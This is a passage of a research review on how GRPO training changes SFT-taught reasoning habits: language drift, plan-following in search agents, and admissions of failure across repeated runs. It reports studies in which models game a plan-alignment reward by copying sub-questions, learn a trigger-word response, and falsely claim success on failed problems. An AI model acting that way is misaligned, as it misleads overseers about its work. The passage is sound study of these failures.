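Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, measured this advantage at successive checkpoints. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned its reasoning by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's output before another team trained it with GRPO. On a set of English problems, they compared responses that mixed English and Chinese with responses in one language. At the start, 25% of responses were mixed, and these scored 0.44 on average against 0.28 for the others. Mixed responses stayed ahead through step 800, and their share rose with training:

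| Training step | Share of mixed responses | Mean score, mixed | Mean score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.69 | – |

The shares are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests samples of about 64 responses per checkpoint. With so few, the dip at step 600 could easily be chance, and the reversed scores at step 1,200 would rest on only nine responses in a single language. A response counts as mixed after one switch, so a share of 100% does not mean that the model had abandoned English. Still, the results are direct evidence for both parts of the mechanism, the higher score and the growing share. The share grew much more gradually than in the Ukrainian run.

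A model with only two options shows how one mechanism can produce both a gradual rise and an apparent switch. It is an illustration, and nobody fitted it to these runs. Let p be the probability of reasoning in English, and let Δ be how much more often English attempts succeed on the same problems. Walton (2020), in *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems*, gives the equation for a learner that chooses among options through a softmax and adjusts its scores by policy gradient, the family of methods to which GRPO belongs. With two options and a learning rate α, the equation reduces to

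dp/dt = 2αΔ · p²(1 − p)²

While p is small, (1 − p)² is close to 1, so growth is roughly proportional to p². One factor of p arises because the learner must sample an English attempt before reinforcing it. The other comes from the softmax, in which a given change in score changes a small probability only slightly. Each doubling therefore takes about half as long as the one before. In the softmax example near the start of the report, the lead in score grew at a constant rate, but here it grows faster as English becomes more common.

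If English starts at 1% and the speed is set so that the first doubling takes 100 steps, the equation gives these times:

| Share of English | Step at which it is reached | Steps since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | – |
| 2% | 100 | 100 |
| 4% | 151 | 51 |
| 8% | 179 | 27 |
| 16% | 194 | 15 |
| 32% | 204 | 10 |
| 64% | 215 | 11 |
| 90% | 236 | 21 |
| 99% | 421 | 185 |

Checks every 100 steps in this run would show English at 1%, 2%, 23% and then 97%. The rise between steps 100 and 300 looks sudden, although the learning rule and the advantage of English never change.

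The starting share strongly affects the timing. At the same speed, English would need about 1,970 steps to grow from 0.1% to 50%, but only about 10 to grow from 25% to 50%. This helps explain why Li and colleagues, whose model already mixed languages in a quarter of its responses, saw no long flat stretch. The time is also inversely proportional to Δ, so an advantage of 4 points instead of 20 would make it five times as long. Qwen's 2,000 steady steps on Korean GSM8K may therefore have been part of a long plateau, so they do not prove that the model would have kept reasoning in Korean indefinitely.

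Plateaus of this length occur in policy-gradient learning. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three options. When the best option started with a probability of 5% and a competing one with 1%, the learner came close to the optimum within 100 iterations. When the two probabilities were swapped, it first moved toward the competing option and took more than 7,000 iterations to get away from it.

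Real training differs from the two-option model in several ways. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the speed, though not much while English is rare. A language model uses the same weights for all problems, so a habit that raises reward on hard problems can spread to easy ones, as in the Korean run. Each problem also has its own starting share and Δ, and averaging over many problems would make the switch look more gradual. Finally, if English has a probability of 1%, then 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no English attempt, so the timing of the switch could vary considerably by chance between repeated runs.

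The target word ratio also doesn't determine p in the two-option model. An English share of 2% could mean that one rollout in fifty is written wholly in English, which GRPO could reinforce as a way of reasoning, or that English terms are scattered through the rollouts. The starting point of the Ukrainian run is uncertain too, because different tables in the paper by Park and colleagues imply an initial Ukrainian share of either about 83% or about 98%. Those figures would give very different waiting times in the model.

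A policy can also learn to switch languages too readily. When Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, from switching to English on Chinese problems, its MATH500 score fell by 5.6 points. But the same restriction raised its score on fill-in problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, where switching to English had reduced its accuracy.

### Paying the model to keep its language

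The obvious remedy is to reward the language as well as the answer. Park and colleagues repeated the Ukrainian run with a language-consistency reward, so that each rollout earned

r = r_correct + 0.5 × (target word ratio)

They also tried a fixed bonus of 0.5 for responses mostly in Ukrainian, and a filter that discarded any rollout with at least half its words in English and sampled a replacement. All three largely prevented the collapse, but accuracy suffered:

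| Training on Ukrainian GSM8K | Accuracy | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Added reward for the share of Ukrainian words | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Fixed bonus for mostly Ukrainian responses | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| Filter against English rollouts | 63.8% | 88.0% |

The model had started at about 54%, so these runs kept roughly half of the original 17-point gain. The filter reduced accuracy about as much as the language rewards did, even though it left the reward for correct answers unchanged. The loss therefore probably came mainly from the model reasoning less well in Ukrainian, rather than from the language reward distracting it from correctness.

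Huang and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy. Their reward weighted correctness and consistency equally, and they added a prompt telling the model which language to use. The model trained on German kept to German on 99.9% of the German test, but its average accuracy across six languages was 52.0%, compared with 61.4% without these controls. The prompt alone lowered accuracy by only about a point but did not restore any German.

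DeepSeek saw milder language drift. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that mixing was most common when the training prompts involved several languages. Park and colleagues later borrowed R1's language reward almost unchanged. DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model first trained on R1's SFT data, which makes the test a closer case of drift from a taught form than the runs on translated GSM8K. Language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward but held steady with it. Mathematics scores were comparable with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower.

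The gradual decline in that test is useful to weigh against the Ukrainian run because the test began with a model that already mixed languages to some extent. DeepSeek's full-scale runs also had a KL penalty, but the penalty would have done less to keep the model in its starting language whenever DeepSeek replaced the reference policy.

It is less clear how well the reward worked in the released model. Li and colleagues found language switches in 27.1% of R1's responses to Chinese problems but only 10.9% of R1-Zero's, even though R1-Zero was trained without the language reward. They suggest that greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, may explain why their results conflict with DeepSeek's account. The two models also differ in their SFT and other training, so the comparison does not isolate the reward's effect.

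The widest test of language rewards, from August 2026, suggests that rewarding reasoning in the prompt's language lowers accuracy less than earlier work had reported. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of 1 to 8 billion parameters in 11 languages, for 500 steps of 512 rollouts each and without a KL penalty. Some runs rewarded reasoning in the prompt's language, and others rewarded reasoning in English. On languages seen in training, the models rewarded for using the prompt's language did so in 94.9% of rollouts. The models rewarded for English were only 1.3 to 4.1 points more accurate, depending on the model.

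Several differences could account for the smaller loss. Park and colleagues trained on translated word problems, whereas Dobler and colleagues trained on generated puzzles and calculations and adjusted their difficulty to what each model could do. They also gave the language reward only when the answer was correct. A correct answer in the right format earned 2 points in the rewarded language and 1.5 in another, so using the prompt's language earned more on average than using English whenever accuracy in the prompt's language exceeded three-quarters of accuracy in English.

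The advantage of English was far above average in some settings. It was largest in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, and for the smallest Gemma model it reached double digits on easier mathematics in Spanish, Thai and Swahili. Dobler and colleagues used one random seed per setting, so some of these exceptions may be noise. Every run rewarded the use of a particular language, so the study shows that a model can keep the language of the prompt with a modest loss of performance, but not how many of the nine models would have abandoned it if rewarded only for correctness.

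For a few training languages, Qwen3-4B-Base and the smallest Gemma kept reasoning in the prompt's language through 500 training steps, even though reasoning in English received a higher reward. This is further evidence that a higher reward does not make models switch languages on any fixed schedule.

A language reward can only reinforce what the model sometimes writes. For this reason, Dobler and colleagues rewarded the prompt's language only where the starting policy already used it in at least 2.5% of its reasoning. The same limit makes timing important once drift has begun. *AdaMame* (2026) reports that plain GRPO did little to correct language collapse in a model that had already undergone SFT. Its training recipe for multilingual reasoning multiplies the reward for correct answers in the language of the question by a factor that grows during training, which leaves the model free to try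 other languages early on. In the two-option model, this delay is risky because the language of the question may become too rare to reinforce before the factor is large enough to protect it.

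## Planned sub-questions in search agents

Qian and colleagues' planning experiments examine the structure of reasoning rather than a surface feature such as its language. They measure structure unusually directly, because a program checks during training whether each thought addresses the sub-question planned for it. The models were also rewarded for keeping this structure, so the results show how it can fail when training is meant to protect it, but not what happens when it isn't rewarded. All the timings are in training steps, with no matching measurements of KL divergence or compute.

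### The format and its rewards

The agents answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Their responses follow the format of the Sydney Opera House example, with a tag called "refine" around the summary that ends each step. The reward is

R = R_ans + 0.1 × (R_fmt + R_plan) if R_ans = 0

R = R_ans otherwise

R_ans is the word overlap (F1) between the model's answer and the correct one. R_fmt is 1 if every tag is present and properly closed and a thought comes directly before each search, 0.5 if only the tags are right, and 0 otherwise. The plan reward depends on the word-overlap measure described earlier, here called the alignment score,

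S = (1/K) × Σ F1(pₖ, tₖ)

where pₖ is the k-th of K sub-questions and tₖ is its thought. R_plan is 1 if S is above 0.25, and otherwise equals S.

Format and planning thus affect the reward only when the answer shares no word with the correct one. But when every answer to a question is wrong, the rollouts differ only in structure, and GRPO magnifies small differences by dividing by the standard deviation. Qian and colleagues sampled five rollouts per question. If all five are wrong and only one earns the extra 0.2, its advantage is 2.0, the same as for one correct answer among five. On hard questions, structure therefore has much more influence than the weights of 0.1 suggest.

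### Copying the plan into the steps

Without the threshold, the plan reward favours thoughts that contain no reasoning, because extra words lower the F1 score. A thought that contains all eight words of its sub-question and 32 other words scores 0.33, while a thought that only copies the sub-question scores 1.

Qian and colleagues tried this version on Qwen2.5-3B-Base. Around step 90, the model began copying its plan word for word into its thoughts, and training collapsed. The "critic score" dropped from 0.6 to 0.1. (GRPO has no critic model, so this is presumably the average reward.) With the threshold, training stayed stable.

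This reward exploit is unusual because the model ended up with far less reward than before. Copying adds at most 0.1, and only when the answer is wrong. The model probably learned to copy because GRPO compares rollouts only within a question. Suppose five wrong rollouts have the right format, four have alignment scores between 0.3 and 0.45, and the fifth copies its plan and scores 1. Without the threshold, the copying rollout gets an advantage of about 2, nearly as much as a lone correct answer would. With the threshold, all five get a reward of 0.2 and the question provides no training signal. Copying learned on hard questions could then spread to questions the model used to answer correctly, much as English spread to easier problems in the Korean run. Qian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

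The threshold of 0.25 leaves room for reasoning, since a thought that includes its whole sub-question can be up to seven times as long as the sub-question and still pass. Average accuracy across seven test sets fell from 43.0% to 42.0% with a threshold of 0.5 and to 41.6% with 0.75, though differences this small could be noise.

The first 90 steps were large. If the batch size of 256 counts questions, the model had written about 115,000 rollouts by then, 12 times as many as in a whole 300-step run by Feng and colleagues.

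### Rising entropy and disengaged reasoning

Even with the threshold, most models failed when Qian and colleagues used reinforcement learning alone to teach them to plan. These models got the plan format from a prompt rather than from examples, so the failures are not, strictly speaking, departures from a supervised reasoning form. In some runs, an earlier stage of reinforcement learning had taught the model to refine evidence.

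| Model and earlier training | Entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base, refining first | Falls smoothly from about 0.5 to 0.1 | Stable; critic score rises to 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, refining first | Stable for about 50 steps, then climbs past 2.5 | Format breaks down and critic score collapses |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, refining first | Stays near 0.06 | Format mostly survives, but thoughts ignore the sub-questions |
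| Qwen2.5-3B-Base, planning before refining | Peaks at 1.0 (step 10) and 0.9 (step 120) | Critic score reaches 0.55, then falls to 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, both at once | – | Accuracy peaks at about 40.5% near step 100, then falls to 35% |

Qwen3-4B-Base's failure reinforced itself. As its word choice became more random, its format became unreliable, so fewer rollouts earned a reward and training had less signal to correct the model. In one example, a Qwen3 model was asked which American actress had studied alongside Doreen Cannon. The retrieved documents named Anne Meara, but the refine passage only repeated the sub-question. The model settled on Dyan Cannon, and its text then broke down into symbols and word fragments. In this response, the plan stopped guiding the reasoning before the text became unreadable, but a single response without a step number does not establish the order of events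 across training.

This kind of collapse can occur without the plan format. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen2.5 models on the same two question sets, rewarding only the final answer. All four collapsed within 300 steps. In one run, the probability of correct responses declined slowly between about steps 60 and 120, even as the reward rose, and then plunged. In the 3-billion-parameter models, entropy surged before the collapse while response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed, so tracking those two measures would have given little warning.

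Deng and colleagues attribute the collapse to GRPO penalising good steps inside wrong responses. By step 140, about 60% of the first searches in wrong responses retrieved the same documents as a correct response. Adding a penalty for lowering the probability of correct responses prevented the collapse. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including numerical instability and sparse rewards.

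Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the four models, failed through rising entropy here but stayed at very low entropy in the planning experiments. The type of failure therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the model.

Qian and colleagues say that in the low-entropy failure, the model keeps the format but writes generic thoughts unconnected to its sub-questions. Their printed example is a more severe failure. Asked who sings a certain song, the model wrote a plan, skipped the thoughts, ran the same search twice and named a singer who appeared in none of the documents. Under their rules, the missing thoughts would have reduced the format reward to zero. Low entropy alone is not enough to identify this failure, because the successful run also ended with an entropy of about 0.1, and entropy falls in many long runs.

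High entropy does not guarantee that reasoning depends on the question either. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained agents on puzzles, mathematics and other tasks for up to 400 steps, and measured how well the reasoning could be matched to its input. The match worsened before task success fell, while entropy stayed high. They call this template collapse, meaning that the reasoning looks varied but hardly depends on the input. Across runs, the best version of their measure correlated with success at 0.39, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

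### Learning the format from examples first

A short SFT pass solved most of these problems. Qian and colleagues generated examples with Qwen2.5-3B-Base, the only model that had learned to plan stably through reinforcement learning. They kept 4,500 responses with the right format and a correct answer, fine-tuned each target model on them for three epochs, and then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning. In the eight runs they plot, entropy after SFT was between 0.12 and 0.28, higher than where Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had been stuck and lower than where Qwen2.5-3B-Base had started.

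All 12 models tested then learned to plan. On questions that require several searches, they beat agents trained to refine but not to plan by an average of 5.3 percentage points, or 4.1 excluding one model whose comparison agent had barely learned the task. Reinforcement learning also improved on SFT alone, raising Qwen2.5-3B-Base's score on these questions from 32.6% to 37.0%.

When Qian and colleagues replaced the original examples with 4,500 correct responses from a 72-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning collapsed in several runs for two of the three target models. This is their closest evidence on a supervised reasoning form, since these models had learned the format from examples and training still broke down. They suggest that the smaller models could not reliably reproduce the larger model's style. Alternatively, the original examples may have worked better because they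 came from a model already trained on the plan reward.

Too much SFT can also hinder later RL. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares Qwen checkpoints after 1.0 and 5.8 epochs of SFT. During GRPO, the ratio between their entropies grew from 4.3 at step 10 to 12.3 by step 400. The low-entropy model produced nearly identical rollouts, so GRPO had little to compare. A DeepSeek model avoided this collapse under the same GRPO settings, so the number of SFT epochs does not predict collapse in every model.

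### Removing the plan reward

Without the plan reward, accuracy on questions that require several searches fell from 37.0% to 35.3% for Qwen2.5-3B-Base and from 36.9% to 34.4% for its instruction-tuned version. This comparison nearly tests what happens when the reward ignores the link between plan and thoughts, although the format reward remained. But Qian and colleagues report only accuracy, not alignment scores, so the loss of about two points could mean either that the thoughts drifted away from the plan or that the models learned less from questions they could not yet answer.

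Another limitation is that the alignment score compares the thoughts with the plan but not the plan with the question, so a model that faithfully carries out a poor plan can still score well. *D²Plan* (2026) gives an example from another search agent, which was asked where Ulrich Walter's employer had its headquarters. Without a reward for the initial plan, the agent added the needless sub-question "Who is Ulrich Walter?" There were 25 such cases in the paper's analysis without the reward and 5 with it.

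Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GlobalRAG*, instead compared each plan with a reference plan and each intermediate answer with a known answer. Removing the reward for intermediate answers lowered accuracy the most, from an average of 27.3% to 23.2% across five test sets. They also faded out all the structure rewards around 90% of the way through training, and accuracy was about two points lower without this fade. It is unclear from their accuracy figures whether the plans persisted through the end of training, when the reward depended almost entirely on the final answer.

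### Plans supplied from outside

A model that follows its own plans well may still make poor use of someone else's. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics problems in *Beyond Accuracy*. They trained Qwen-2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning and no SFT, first on 40,000 problems and then on 5,700 hard ones with partial solutions as hints. GPT-4.1 turned reference solutions into outline plans, which graduate students checked. The researchers compared each model's accuracy with and without the plans.

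The plans reduced the base model's accuracy on four of five benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, accuracy with a plan stayed level or rose slightly, except on the hardest benchmark, AIME24, where the final model's accuracy fell from 50.4% to 47.9%. The model attempted each of the 30 AIME24 problems eight times, so the drop is about six of 240 attempts.

Wang, Ming and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helps models develop their own strategies, which an outside plan can disrupt. However, their test measures accuracy rather than compliance with the plan, and the prompt allowed the model to adapt the plan. In one AIME24 problem about a game with tokens, the model followed the plan but made a mistake in carrying it out, missing half of the losing positions and answering 405 instead of 809.

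The final model also solved every sub-problem for only 17.5% of the AIME24 problems, compared with 50.4% accuracy on whole problems. This gap is weaker evidence of disordered reasoning than it looks, because a model with a 70% chance of solving each of five independent sub-problems would solve all five only about 17% of the time.

Two later studies measured how closely models follow plans. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 attempts at coding tasks by four models under different versions of a plan to find the bug, reproduce it, fix it and check the fix. DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan least closely. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, followed it more closely, but the two differ in more than reinforcement learning. Without a plan, the models fell back on workflows learned in training, and they performed worse with a poor plan than with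 none.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave three models their own plans to execute and counted a run as faithful only if every checkable step occurred in order. On three benchmarks, 12% to 45% of runs were faithful, and on a fourth, 42% to 68% were. The models followed longer plans less often. On one web-browsing benchmark, Qwen3.6 followed 31.5% of plans with four or five steps but only 4.2% of those with more than ten. The study did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so the deviations may have existed before that training.

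## Admissions of failure across repeated training runs

A model that fails to solve a problem can admit it, stop without comment, or present a wrong answer as correct. Feng and colleagues used SFT to teach models to admit failure, then trained them on an outcome reward that ignored admissions. They repeated the same training 20 times, which makes it possible to tell a trend from variation between runs. Their proxy for reasoning structure is the share of failed attempts that the model acknowledges. They tracked this share over training steps, measured distance from the starting policy a few times, and did not measure compute.

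### Teaching a model to admit failure

In Countdown, the main task, the model must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The starting policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after supervised fine-tuning on 865 correct solutions and 135 failure reports. To make the failure reports, Feng and colleagues gave a model targets it could not reach, stopped it after at least eight attempts and added a short, accurate admission of failure. They then trained the starting policy for 300 steps of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

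At intervals, the researchers sampled 24 responses to each of 20 test problems. The disclosure rate is the share of finished but wrong responses whose reasoning contains a phrase such as "unable to find" or "closest". A program searches for these phrases, and its results matched a human reviewer's on 80 of 97 responses. It can miss admissions phrased in words it doesn't search for, which matters more in longer runs.

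Some wrong responses that don't admit failure falsely claim success. In one, the model confirmed that 18 − 5 − 3 makes 10, as required, and then answered 18 − 5 − 3 + 5, which makes 15. These false claims accounted for 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the run.

### Twenty runs of one recipe

After 300 steps, the disclosure rate ranged from 0.257 to 0.903 across the 20 runs. The solve rate varied less, from 0.340 to 0.490, and had almost no correlation with the disclosure rate (r ≈ −0.03). Choosing the most accurate of these models would therefore be close to choosing a disclosure rate at random.

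The average rate hardly moved, while the standard deviation (SD) between runs tripled:

| Training step | Mean disclosure rate | SD between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.677 | – |
| 15 | 0.691 | 0.061 |
| 60 | 0.708 | 0.095 |
| 150 | 0.666 | 0.139 |
| 210 | 0.678 | 0.132 |
| 300 | 0.628 | 0.185 |

Ten runs ended above the starting rate and ten below it. Because the results vary so much, the 95% interval for the average change is about −0.14 to +0.04, and even 20 runs are too few to tell whether the habit was declining. Reducing the margin of error to 0.05 would take more than 50 runs.

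Sampling noise explains little of the spread. Each model failed about 280 times on the test, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.03. Disclosure rates also ranged widely, from 0.12 to 0.88, on 80 other problems. This check addressed a greater concern, because Feng and colleagues had chosen the original problems from those on which the starting policy failed and admitted it.

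When the reward does not depend on some part of the reasoning, longer training may make runs differ more without lowering the average across them. Measuring a single run more often does not make up for the lack of other runs.

Individual runs did not move steadily in one direction either. Their ranking at step 150 barely predicted their ranking at step 300, the end of training (correlation 0.14, interval −0.34 to 0.56). If disclosure had followed a random walk, its SD would have grown with the square root of the number of steps, from 0.139 at step 150 to about 0.197 at step 300, close to the observed 0.185. But a random walk would also have produced a correlation of about 0.7. The much lower observed correlation implies that many runs changed direction, and that a typical run moved by about 0.2 in the second half of training.

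Rewarded quantities tend to vary less between runs. Khatri and colleagues found that the fitted ceiling on performance varied by only about ±0.02 over three runs of their recipe. But models with similar solve rates can fail in different ways. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained programming models from a shared SFT checkpoint, using rewards that tested efficiency with varying strictness. Late in training, the models solved nearly the same share of hard problems, but those trained on looser tests more often ran out of time or memory, while those trained on stricter tests more often gave wrong answers or crashed.

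Two smaller studies found that other behaviours varied widely across runs. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) taught a model to answer a trigger word with a nonsense word, and rewarded this only in the first 200 of 1,000 training steps. At the end of training, three runs with identical settings produced the nonsense word in 100%, 40% and 70% of test responses. The percentages are rough because each run had only 20 test prompts, but sampling noise alone would not produce a 60-point gap.

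Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained a model to decide when to speak in a group conversation and measured how much its decisions depended on the content of its reasoning. When they rewarded only accuracy, this measure was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 across three seeds. Each result was statistically significant within its own run, so a team that trained only one seed could have confidently reported either a positive or a negative effect.

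### Branching from a saved state

Changing the seed alters the order of the training problems and the random draws that produce each response. To separate the two effects, Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run, including the optimiser and the random-number generators. They then restored it ten times, keeping the problem order fixed and changing only the random draws for later responses.

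The ten runs all continued from the same checkpoint, saved at step 150, and their disclosure rates at step 300 ranged from 0.11 to 0.88. The first half of training had therefore not determined whether the final model would usually admit its failures.

This was the widest spread among eight tests. Four tracked admissions, and four tracked a neutral phrase that the model had learned to write after failing. The standard deviation within a test ranged from 0.07 to 0.27, with a median of 0.10. Continuations of the same run from step 240 ended between 0.18 and 0.53, so a high disclosure rate was no longer likely by then, although the last 60 steps could still change the rate substantially. In a second run, all continuations stayed above 0.55, whether they started at step 150 or step 240.

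Even rounding errors can change a run's outcome. A computer rounds the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Feng and colleagues kept the seed and the 32 rollouts per step fixed, but processed the rollouts in groups of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. In exact arithmetic, all six versions would compute the same update. Their final disclosure rates ranged from 0.186 to 0.848, and their solve rates from 0.327 to 0.463.

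The first batch of rollouts was identical in every version. After the first update, the weights differed slightly, which was enough to change a sampled word, and from then on each model learned from different text. When Feng and colleagues repeated one version exactly, all five repetitions matched bit for bit, but moving to another type of GPU changed the disclosure rate from 0.787 to 0.204 at a similar solve rate. Fixing the random seed therefore does not make a result representative of the recipe, or even repeatable on different hardware.

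### Habits that the reward leaves open

A reward can change how often individual runs admit failure without changing the average across runs. Once an attempt has failed, the reward is zero whether or not the model admits it, so both endings receive the same negative advantage. Suppose the model admits 70% of its failures, and let g be its score for admitting minus its score for not admitting. With an advantage of −1, an update (before scaling by the learning rate) lowers g by 0.3 if the sampled response contains an admission and raises it by 0.7 if it doesn't. The average change is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, but any particular batch still pushes g up or down.

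This corresponds to Δ = 0 in the two-option model of language switching, where Δ is the difference in success between the options. The equation describes averages, so it predicts no movement in this case, but real training samples only a few rollouts at a time.

Negative credit from failed responses cannot be the main source of the variation in disclosure. When Feng and colleagues removed it in 20 paired runs, disclosure varied as much as before, while the solve rate fell by about 6 points. The rest of the training is a likelier source, because learning to solve problems changes weights that also affect how the model ends a failed attempt.

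Another of their experiments shows that results from a few runs can be misleading. In three pairs of runs, exempting the words of the admission from negative credit raised disclosure by 0.19 on average, a statistically significant increase. In new sets of 15 and 20 pairs, the increase was about 0.05, which was indistinguishable from zero.

To check whether the instability was specific to admissions of failure, Feng and colleagues tested a neutral phrase, "Thanks for the question." They put it at the start of the reasoning in half of the SFT examples, chosen regardless of the problem or outcome. The starting policy wrote the phrase in 49% of responses. After 300 steps, the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across 20 runs.

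They then ended every prompt with marker A or marker B, and included the phrase in the SFT examples only when the prompt ended with A. All 20 runs followed this rule perfectly at step 150. At step 300, 19 still did, and the other followed it 99.3% of the time. The reward did not depend on the phrase in either experiment, so the difference came from how firmly SFT had specified when to use it.

The two-option calculation is consistent with this. The typical effect of one update on a probability p is proportional to (p(1 − p))^1.5, which is more than 100 times larger at 50% than at 99%. A planning format that a model almost always follows should therefore be less prone to this kind of wandering than one it follows half the time. Pressure from the reward itself could still change it, as in the runs that switched to English.

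The meaning of the phrase had less effect on how much the runs varied. The standard deviations between runs were 0.141 and 0.229 for two wordings of the admission. They were 0.172 and 0.088 for two irrelevant sentences, one about roses and one about a copper kettle, that the model had learned to write after failing.

Much of the variation in admissions also depended on a blank line, which came before the failure report in the SFT examples. Feng and colleagues cut failed responses just after the last attempt, inserted the blank line and let each model continue. The average admission rate rose from 0.71 to 0.83, and the SD between runs fell from 0.156 to 0.069. Adding a message that the verifier had found the answer wrong did not narrow the spread further.

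The models could evidently still write the taught admission, and they differed in how readily they began one. But they almost never produced a blank line at that point on their own (probability below 0.1%), so the test does not show why the unedited responses differed. It also does not show whether a model that wrote no admission had detected its error.

### Other models and longer training

Disclosure varied widely between runs across several models and tasks. Across 20 runs of OLMo-2-1B, it ranged from 0.072 to 0.903, while the solve rate stayed between 0.375 and 0.492. When the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to find shortest paths through grids, disclosure ranged from 0 to 0.986. Over eight runs of a 32-billion-parameter model that was prompted to report failure, with no SFT on reports, disclosure ranged from 0.056 to 0.628.

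Admission rates seemed to vary less between runs in other settings. Eight runs with a stabilised version of PPO ended between 0.673 and 0.814, although these models solved fewer problems. Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4 did not show the large spread, and Phi-4 admitted failure at a high rate in every run. The spread was 0.194 for Llama-3.2-3B and only 0.076 for a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each of these four models had just three runs. Three runs with the main experiment's standard deviation would span about 0.31 on average, so Llama's smaller spread could easily be chance, but the distilled model's is less likely to be.

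The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model is an exception to the stable average. Feng and colleagues selected problems on which its outputs admitted failure before reinforcement learning. After 300 steps without a KL penalty, its mean disclosure rate on those problems was 0.32. Its solve rates also varied, from 0.150 to 0.561 across 19 runs. Average disclosure can therefore fall sharply even when the reward ignores it.

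Feng and colleagues extended a few sets of runs beyond step 300 and call the results mixed:

| Model | Runs | Last step | Disclosure at the last step | SD, step 300 to last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 600 | 0.039, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.273 to 0.023 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, penalty on length | 3 | 600 | 0.404, 0.651, 0.667 | 0.092 to 0.148 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 600 | 0.000 to 0.918 | 0.306 to 0.396 |
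| OLMo-2-7B | 3 | 1,200 | 0.873, 0.000, 0.555 | 0.099 to 0.442 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 600 | 0.666, 0.886, 0.833 | 0.221 to 0.115 |
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B, two recipes | 4 | 600 | 0.797 to 0.961 | 0.049 to 0.078 |

The spread widened in four of the six rows. In the first row it narrowed because all three models had nearly stopped using the phrases the program searches for. So the flat average over 300 steps may have been the early part of a decline that some runs reached sooner than others. Feng and colleagues raise this possibility but consider it unproven with only three runs.

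A model that has stopped admitting failure may also be hard to train to do so again. In the programming experiments, rewarding accurate failure reports had no effect once the model had stopped sampling them, just as a language reward cannot bring back a language that no longer appears in the rollouts.

Some of the apparent losses are changes of wording. The broadest detector still found admissions in 10% to 22% of failures in the three Qwen runs where the rate had fallen to nearly zero. In one run of the distilled model, continued to step 1,200, the phrase list gave a rate of 0.067, while detectors that looked for the content of an admission gave about 0.9. The narrowing of the spread across Gemma runs also depends on the detector, but it disappears under the original phrase list, where the three runs ended at 0.676, 0.004 and 0.787.

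### Anchoring failed responses to the starting policy

A developer could simply reward admissions, but that requires knowing in advance which habits are worth keeping and being able to score them. Feng and colleagues instead penalised the model for moving away from its starting policy, and only on failed responses in the correct format. They added this term to the training loss:

(β / 32,768) × Σ (r − 1 − ln r)

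The penalty sums the K3 estimator over every word or word fragment of each failed response, with β = 0.04. Correct responses carry no penalty, so the model can still change how it writes them.

In 20 matched pairs of runs on Countdown, this reference anchoring reduced the SD of the disclosure rate from 0.189 to 0.089. (The 0.189 comes from a second test of the original 20 runs; the first test gave 0.185.) Anchoring also slowed learning. By step 300, the anchored models had reached about the same average solve rate as the unanchored models at step 150, when the unanchored models' SD was 0.139. Slower learning could therefore account for about half of the reduction, and the other half remains when models with similar solve rates are compared.

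| Setting | SD of disclosure relative to unanchored runs | Change in solve rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown, failed responses | 47% | −6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown, all responses | 36% | −8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path, failed responses | 30% | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown, failed responses | 32% | +6.9 |

At 7 billion parameters, anchoring raised accuracy as well as consistency. It also raised mean disclosure from 0.32 to 0.80 and cut false claims of success from 27% to 14% of failures. Feng and colleagues do not conclude that larger models can be anchored without losing accuracy, since this result comes from one model on one task. The unanchored 7-billion-parameter runs varied widely in accuracy, so the penalty may have helped by preventing some runs from going wrong.

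The timing of the penalty seems to matter. Feng and colleagues continued training from ten states saved at step 150 of anchored runs, with the anchor either on or off. Keeping it on reduced the SD among continuations from 0.138 to 0.065 but lowered the solve rate by about 4 points. Introducing the anchor for the first time at step 150 also reduced the spread on average, but the reduction was not statistically clear.

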